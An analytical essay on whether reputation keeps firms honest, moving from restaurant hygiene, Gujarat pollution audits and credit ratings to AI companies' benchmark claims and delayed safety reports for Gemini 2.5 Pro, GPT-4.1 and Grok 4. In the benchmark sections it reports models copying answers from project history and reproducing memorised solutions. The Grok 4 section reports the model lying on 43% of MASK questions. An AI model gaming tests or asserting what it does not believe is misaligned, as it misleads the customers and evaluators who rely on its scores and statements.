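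Reputation had some effect even without the cards. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants an incentive to stay clean, and that the incentive was stronger in areas with more repeat customers. Franchised branches, which have separate owners but share the chain's name, tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation, as Tirole's theory of collective reputation predicts. Hygiene still improved significantly when the cards arrived, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

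### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Restaurants in Los Angeles could not choose their inspector, but in financial accounting, food safety and many other fields, companies hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when that arrangement changes (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

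Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (roughly $200), far less than it costs to collect and analyse the samples. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

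Reputation rewarded the wrong behaviour in this market. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor had reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants could shop around for a favourable report. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them, so honest auditors had little to gain.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued under the ordinary system, and the rest had their audits under new rules:

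| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Higher pay for accuracy | No | In the second year |

Independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, in what were called backchecks. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also ordered backchecks at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors, to measure how accurate normal reports were.

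Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit when the backcheck put it above the limit. Many of the false readings were only just within the limit, perhaps because a suspiciously clean result might have attracted attention. The reform cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it does not depend on the reform having attracted more honest auditors.

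About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. The regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Managers presumably realised that the regulator would now receive accurate reports and might act on them.

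Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Backchecks alone would do little while plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements. The evidence comes from two years in one state, and the researchers warn that it may not apply to other sectors. The audits also measured a quantity that a second technician could measure again with the same equipment. A conclusion that an AI model poses "low" risk can't be rechecked that way, even if someone other than the developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

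### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, but far more valuable reputations. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many securities built from American home loans failed despite top ratings. This damaged the case for the arrangement. Its defenders had argued that no agency would sell a good grade, because investors would stop trusting its ratings and borrowers would then stop paying for them.

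In *Rating the Raters* (2009), Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet examined whether reputation keeps credit rating agencies honest. In their model, an agency can build a reputation by telling the truth and later exploit it by inflating ratings. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products, such as bundles of mortgages. When rating complex products brings in most of its income, the agency sometimes inflates its ratings.

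A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the mix of income matters. Suppose inflating ratings would double an agency's income from complex products for a year, and its expected loss from being found out is 40% of a year's total income. An agency that earns 100 a year, 20 of it from complex products, would gain 20 by inflating and expect to lose 40, so it stays honest. If 50 of the 100 came from complex products, it would gain 50 and still expect to lose only 40, so the honesty condition would fail even though investors are no more forgiving than before.

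*Rating the Raters* is a theoretical paper and does not measure how much ratings were inflated. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that looked at actual ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team whose ratings investors received. The gap in accuracy predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Both results fit a conflict of interest, though neither came from an experiment.

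Few reforms have changed the basic arrangement. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress placed the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had testified in favour of requiring it. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an agency would earn its fee whatever grade it gave. But an issuer unhappy with the grade could still hire another agency next time.

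By the same logic, Google may have more to lose from a false safety claim, relative to what it gains, than a company that sells only AI models, because Google earns most of its income outside AI. This is true only if customers who catch the false claim come to distrust Google's other products too, and they may not.

### Share prices after fraud and pollution

Restaurant revenue and audit reports each cover one kind of penalty. A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to lose from every source, so economists have used it to estimate the total reputational penalty. They measure how far the shares fall when news of misconduct breaks, after adjusting for the wider market. They then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs and, in cases of accounting fraud, the part of the fall that corrects for the inflated accounts. The remainder is the estimated reputational loss, from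 customers who buy less, suppliers who ask for stricter terms and lenders who charge more.

Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin applied this method to accounting fraud in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008). They studied 585 companies against which the SEC took action for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar of inflated market value, a company lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the misrepresentation was revealed. Of the $3.08, $0.36 was due to expected legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Overall, the reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times the legal and regulatory penalties combined.

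By contrast, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. Investors apparently expected the companies to pay their fines and clean-up costs and then carry on doing business much as before.

The usual explanation is that people punish a company for harm it might do to them. A lender that learns of false accounts has reason to doubt the figures in its own loan agreement, so it charges more or refuses to lend. A company that buys steel from a mill has no such reason to leave when the mill pollutes a river, because the steel is as good as before. The people downstream are harmed, but they have no contract with the mill to cancel. In support of this, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found larger reputational losses at companies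 that depended more on informal trust with the firms and people they dealt with.

Both estimates count any loss that is not otherwise explained as lost reputation, so they will be too high if a fraud reveals that a business was weaker than investors thought, or if legal costs turn out higher than the researchers assumed. The studies also include only misconduct that came to light, so they don't measure q, the chance that outsiders discover it.

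John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found a similar pattern in Britain when they studied penalties that the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange had imposed on companies (*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, 2017). When the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines. Companies that had harmed third parties suffered no such loss. This is better evidence for the explanation than a comparison of fraud with pollution, because the cases came from one country and one area of law.

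### Whether the pattern applies to AI

AI companies make safety claims about harm to customers and harm to strangers, sometimes in the same system card. A business whose coding agent deletes its database can switch to another developer, but a person killed in an attack with a pathogen that a chatbot helped design may never have used the chatbot. If the pattern from other industries holds, a company will lose far more business by exaggerating its agent's reliability than by exaggerating how well its model refuses to help with weapons.

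One objection is that a polluter need not have lied to anyone, whereas a false safety claim is a lie even if strangers would suffer the harm, and a customer who discovers it may wonder what else the company has lied about. Neither of the American share-price studies tests the effect of lying to customers about harm to strangers, because accounting fraud misleads a company's own investors and most environmental violations involve no false statement to customers. Volkswagen's emissions scandal of 2015 comes closer. The company had fitted diesel cars with software that made them look cleaner in official tests than they were on the road, and the extra pollution harmed the public. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023) that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' sales in the United States by about 105,000 vehicles, mainly because buyers' distrust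 spread to them.

A lie about harm to strangers can therefore reduce sales for both the company and its competitors. But Volkswagen's lie also harmed its customers, who had paid for clean cars and got dirty ones that might lose resale value. By contrast, if an AI developer overstated its safeguards against biological weapons, a law firm that uses its chatbot to draft contracts would not get worse contracts.

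Customers have a personal reason to care about an AI catastrophe, which could kill them along with everyone else, but switching supplier would barely protect them. A customer who leaves a careless AI developer is still exposed to almost all of the danger from its models, unlike a driver who avoids the next unnecessary repair by leaving a dishonest mechanic. Each customer bears the full burden of switching and gets only a tiny share of the benefit, which is also why buyers rarely punish polluters on their own. Large customers, or many customers acting together, could have more effect.

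Law can fill part of this gap. An AI company that misleads the public about dangers to strangers may, like the American polluters, lose little beyond its legal penalties. Where those penalties are small, better checking might expose false claims without the company losing much. In Gujarat, the plants had reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator could punish them.

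## Benchmark scores, which outsiders can rerun

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks measure capability rather than safety. Capability scores still matter for safety, because a company has to know what a model can do before it can judge how dangerous the model is. OpenAI tracks coding ability partly for that reason. If reputation keeps AI companies honest about anything, it should be about benchmark scores, because outsiders can rerun the tests.

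### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website that ranks chatbots by having visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, one of them, Maverick, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta entered a version of Maverick called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on the LMArena leaderboard, but released a different version for download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed the two were the same until they tried the public release and found that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers.

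On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that Llama 4 consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in them. LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 11 April that version was in 32nd place, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

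The number Meta published was not false, and the word "experimental" was accurate. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta did not mention that the ranking belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away. Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

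The correction took about a week. As a result, Meta fell thirty places on the leaderboard and faced some headlines about cheating. LMArena announced that it would update its policies to prevent the same confusion in future.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned the problems and kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its unreleased model o3. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, saying on a livestream that every model then available scored below 2%, while o3 could "get over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer.

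OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own results, in which the released model solved only about 10% of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

The gap has several innocent explanations. OpenAI had probably used more computing power in December than the released model uses, and the results it published then included a lower bound that matched Epoch's figure. According to Candid.Technology, Epoch suggested that its testing process might have differed from OpenAI's, and it had used an updated version of the problem set. OpenAI explained the gap by saying it had "tuned" the released o3 for speed, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). Since the model, the computing power and the problems may all have changed, we can't tell from the two percentages whether the December claim was true. Epoch's test did show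 customers how well the released model performed, which was probably less well than many of them had expected.

The correction came two days after o3's release and four months after the claim. The general public could not use o3 before the release, so most outsiders could not check the higher figure. The public consequence for OpenAI was a round of unflattering coverage. By then, Crouse notes, newer OpenAI models had overtaken o3, so buyers had less reason to care about its score.

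Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems, and that OpenAI can see all of them and their solutions except for a holdout set. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep the funding secret until the day OpenAI unveiled o3, and that the funding became widely known only after an Epoch contractor complained online. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder describes this as a verbal agreement.

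Even so, Epoch published a result that embarrassed its funder, which many of the pollution auditors in Gujarat had been unwilling to do. One difference is that Epoch had kept the right to test any model and publish what it found. Another is that once the public associated the FrontierMath name with Epoch, OpenAI could not move it to another institute the way the plants in Gujarat could hire another auditor.

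### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it the tasks and controls what it remembers between steps. This mattered on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games with no instructions. A player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and scores better by using fewer moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game.

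The foundation tests every company's model with the same simple harness to compare them fairly. OpenAI objected to this in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again. Once the record of a game grew too long, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of dropping it, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

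When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize ran the new model both ways on games that it keeps back from the public. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, gives the score at each level of reasoning effort:

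| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's performance more than reasoning effort did. Astra did much better on the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

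OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. Its table set that figure beside 7.8% for Sol, but the two models had run on different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while a footnote disclosed that Astra had run on OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. If OpenAI's settings had the same proportional effect on the hidden games as on the public ones, Sol would score about 22% on the Provider Adapter, and Astra's score there would be between four and five times as high.

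Because ARC Prize published both scores, readers could see on launch day how much of the 99.9% depended on the harness. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower figure that day. ARC Prize also said it was "not claiming" that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That made it harder to cite the benchmark as proof that OpenAI had reached AGI.

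TNW (2026) compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and the comparison spread widely. TNW later corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In fairness to OpenAI, that article says any developer can use the same settings through documented features of OpenAI's service. It adds that with a harness built by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra was not the only model with a near-perfect score.

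The Provider Adapter may well be the better guide for customers, since it is closer to how they will use the model, but the Standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize now labels and reports both. The episode did OpenAI little visible harm, because Astra had the best score on both harnesses and the launch post kept the 99.9% figure.

### Scores that moved after publication

The same launch post shows how much harder it is to judge a score on a company's private test. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed five metrics within hours. It changed Astra's listed hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, from 4.2% to 2% and then back. It also changed the FrontierMath score it listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83% by the next day, and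 has since restored the original figure.

OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that the revised figures were its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what they had changed when they revise a figure.

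An outsider with access to FrontierMath could rerun Fable 5.1 to see which of the three numbers was right. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for the hallucination rate, because the test is internal. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't work out whether chance could explain the difference between 4.2% and 2%.

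### Why a correction may cost so little

The organisations that ran the benchmarks also checked the scores for Llama 4, o3 and Astra. LMArena, Epoch and ARC Prize had the tasks or the records, and each needed people to trust its results. The chance of discovery in the honesty condition was high, but it is much less clear what share of the trust premium each company lost.

Forlini notes that topping a leaderboard can help a company win customers and recruit engineers, so losing a place should do it some harm. But there is no record like the Los Angeles tax records, which showed what a hygiene grade was worth to a restaurant, to show how much business Meta or OpenAI lost. The loss could easily be small, because coding and conversation are experience goods, and a firm that has tried a model on its own work can largely ignore the leaderboard.

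Each company also had a defence. Meta had used the word "experimental", Chen had mentioned "aggressive" settings, and OpenAI had written a footnote. All three disputes were about the conditions under which the scores were obtained rather than whether the company had invented them. Checking may therefore deter companies from making up scores while leaving them free to choose flattering conditions. Three well-known controversies can't show how common this pattern is, but it would explain why the checkers responded with rules about labelling.

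### When the test itself is wrong

An outsider can rerun a flawed test, get the same score and still be misled. OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had helped select in 2024. Companies then widely used the set to advertise their models. Each task describes a bug in open-source software. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works.

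OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

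Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the instructions alone, a model that hadn't memorized the official solutions could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found signs of memorization. It used one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, which they must have seen in training. The tasks come from public software projects, so models could be trained on them without any company intending to cheat.

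Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a benchmark a model has seen in training. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency survey that found no major developer adequately reported the overlap between its training data and the tests.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Researchers working with AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and others accepted incomplete ones. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound,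 a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

OpenAI had an interest in this result. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models copied the answer from a project's stored history. When Artificial Analysis substituted another test, Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the firm's coding index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Nobody had misreported a score, but customers who had compared the two agents on the old index would have picked the wrong leader.

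FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 both keep some questions secret to make it harder for models to learn the answers, but this means fewer people can check the results. A practical compromise is for an organisation other than the developer to hold the questions and publish the scores, though this works only if the public trusts that organisation.

### How many claims outsiders can check

Companies publish many claims that are harder to test than benchmark scores. In *From Claim to Check*, an audit presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Chaudhury examined whether outsiders could verify such claims from the information released with them. The audit covered 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers, and scored each claim on six fields relevant to reproducing it. Only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable.

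Claims in the audit failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was incompletely described, or outsiders lacked access to what they needed to repeat it. The episodes above are not from the audit, but they include examples of each problem. "Saturates ARC-AGI-3" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which harness was used. A hallucination rate reported without the number of test items leaves the test incompletely described. Most outsiders had no access to o3 between December 2024 and April 2025.

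Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and it is small. The 21% is about 13 of 61 claims. Even if those 61 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 33%. Each document also supplied about four claims on average, so one unusually careful or careless document could noticeably change the result. A claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true.

A larger study had similar results for safety claims in particular. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a set of standard evaluations. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims were, the lowest share of any type. The 38.1% is not directly comparable with the smaller study's overall percentage, since a claim can be well supported without including enough detail for anyone to repeat the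 test.

### Requiring evidence before publication

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, should require authors to list every safety claim in a paper along with the evidence needed to check it. By default, authors would publish the test questions, code, marking rules and exact model version.

The main objection is that some of this material, such as a full test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, is too dangerous to publish. In such cases, authors could show the evidence to a confidential panel and publish only a summary, with reasons for what they left out. If even a panel could not see the evidence, authors could still describe their results, but could not use them to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

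The paper gives an invented example of a study that contains all three levels of evidence. The researchers could publish everything behind a claim that training raised a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94% on a public set of harmful prompts. A panel would examine the 2,400 confidential prompts behind a claim that the model falls below a threshold for helping with weapons. The researchers could mention that 90 days of monitoring suggested no rise in incidents, but only as background.

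Under the proposal, authors would answer five extra questions on the submission form in the first year. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine at most five papers per round, and a body such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute could host it. Labels on accepted papers and penalties for misuse would follow in the third year. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare the panel to the ethics boards that review confidential patient data and to the teams that examine software vulnerabilities before publication.

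This addresses the danger of publication well, but it replaces a check anyone could make with trust in a few reviewers. The paper admits the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the companies they would review. It would exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years, which protects the panel's independence but shrinks the pool further.

A bigger limitation is that companies can publish system cards and launch posts without a conference, and most of the claims that customers and lawmakers read appear there. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that when a company can't submit a claim even to confidential review, "that is information about the claim". Their second point is the unraveling argument again, which works only if readers know that the company could have had the claim reviewed and trust it less for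 not doing so. Diners in Los Angeles did not treat a missing hygiene card that way.

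## Late and missing safety reports in 2025

If a company publishes no safety report, outsiders have no claim to disprove. Reputation can still work if readers notice the missing report and trust the company less, as the theory of unraveling predicts. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) each released a prominent model without the usual report.

Readers had good reason to expect a safety report, because all three companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says that signatories promised to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. They could withhold details that would increase the danger or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Google had also pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report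 on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

| Model | Release | First safety report | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, after 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August, after 42 days | None given |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

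Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. On 2 April, eight days after the release, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model beforehand and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published the card, according to Nolan and Kahn.

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a model card because it was releasing the model experimentally to collect feedback. She said it would publish one when it launched the finished product. But TIME points out that Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, only days earlier.

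Google's short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which appeared on 16 April, mentioned evaluations under the company's safety framework but gave no results from them. It reported results for five automated tests of everyday safety only as changes from an older model. Violations of Google's text policies, for example, had fallen by 3.6 percentage points. Without the starting figure, a reader could not tell whether they had fallen from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

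Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that he took the missing results as a sign that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, and perhaps still had not. The theory of unraveling predicts that readers will draw this kind of inference. He also allowed for a more innocent explanation, that Google had a new policy of withholding results until the full launch. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

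On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. The document supplied the results that Bankston had found missing, but by then people had been using the model for weeks. A longer report followed in late June, three months after the release.

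In the card of 16 April, Google promised to publish additional reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". The introduction to its 9 May version no longer mentioned these reports.

On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published the best-organised objection, an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future reports, and name the outside bodies that test each model and say when they tested it.

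Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered a question that Google had previously avoided. Its spokesperson told TIME that the outside testers also included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the Institute had received the model only after its release. The Institute's late access partly supported the critics, since the Seoul signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment, with help from independent evaluators "as appropriate". The reply, as quoted in TIME and in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), contained no timetable and no new definition of deployment.

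Parliamentarians can in principle put strong pressure on companies by threatening to replace a voluntary promise with a law, but this threat was weak in 2025. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for technology until that September, had said before the 2024 election that he would require companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans to regulate AI. The signatories could still embarrass Google, which seems to have been enough to make it name the testers but not change its policy.

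### GPT-4.1

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get its own system card because it was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. It released those two models the same week, with a safety report.

This argument has some merit. If a company has thoroughly tested its most capable model, a weaker one is unlikely to add a new danger, and testing every minor release would use up staff time. The White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. But GPT-4.1, though weaker than o3, was stronger than GPT-4o, the older model whose risks OpenAI had assessed and found to be below its danger threshold. OpenAI reported in its launch post that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to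 GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Kahn and Nolan conclude that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not.

Readers could also infer less from OpenAI's silence than from Google's. Google had said that it held test results, so everyone knew it was withholding something. Readers could not tell from OpenAI's statement whether the company had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous capabilities and withheld the results, or had decided that testing was unnecessary. Dye's model predicts that silence will go unpunished in this situation.

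At least one customer objected. Reece (2025), a blogger who paid for OpenAI's services, wrote that the missing report was "a little concerning" but that he did not want to overreact. He did not threaten to take his business elsewhere. His reaction is only an anecdote, but it is about what one would expect from a customer when the omission did not affect his own work.

Some safety scores were available when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was worse than o3, and 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people. These scores measure how well the model resisted misuse. The dispute was about how much harm it could do if someone got past its safeguards, which the scores don't measure.

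### Grok 4

xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests, and on 9 July 2025 it did the same with Grok 4. It offered no reason. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a system card existed and got no answer.

This time researchers at rival companies complained in public. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and said it departed from the practice of other major laboratories. He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint and, according to Futurism, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that usually published such information.

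Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, rejected the claim that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. His statement confirmed that xAI had results to publish, so the company could no longer benefit from doubt about whether it had tested the model.

xAI eventually published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August. TIME still reported on 29 August that xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, so either the magazine missed the card or xAI put it online later than its date suggests. The card has seven pages before the references and answered much of what Marks had asked. It names the tests and gives the scores, including some unflattering ones. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and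 71%, while human experts scored 22.1%. Grok 4 also lied on 43% of the questions in MASK, a test that pressures models to say what they do not believe.

xAI wrote that it had installed filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and judged the overall risk to be "low". This was therefore a case in which a company had kept quiet about something that readers would have wanted to know. A model that outperforms experts on questions about virus experiments is not necessarily dangerous, but its safety depends heavily on the filters.

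The card's results on refusals and honesty come from the versions on sale in August, so they do not show what xAI knew at launch. By then xAI had changed Grok's instructions at least once, because Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views when asked for its own. The card does not mention this behaviour, which Marks had also complained about. The card also omits the date xAI installed the filters, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether people could use Grok 4 without them in July.

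Critics then turned to the quality of what xAI had published. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework released with the company's first card would reduce risk very little.

### How much the rivals' criticism achieved

Researchers at other laboratories can withhold their respect from xAI and make it harder for the company to hire people who care what their peers think. The sequence of events suggests that this pressure had some effect. xAI had published no model card for any earlier model, but it published one within six weeks of the criticism. It followed with the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) six days later and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November.

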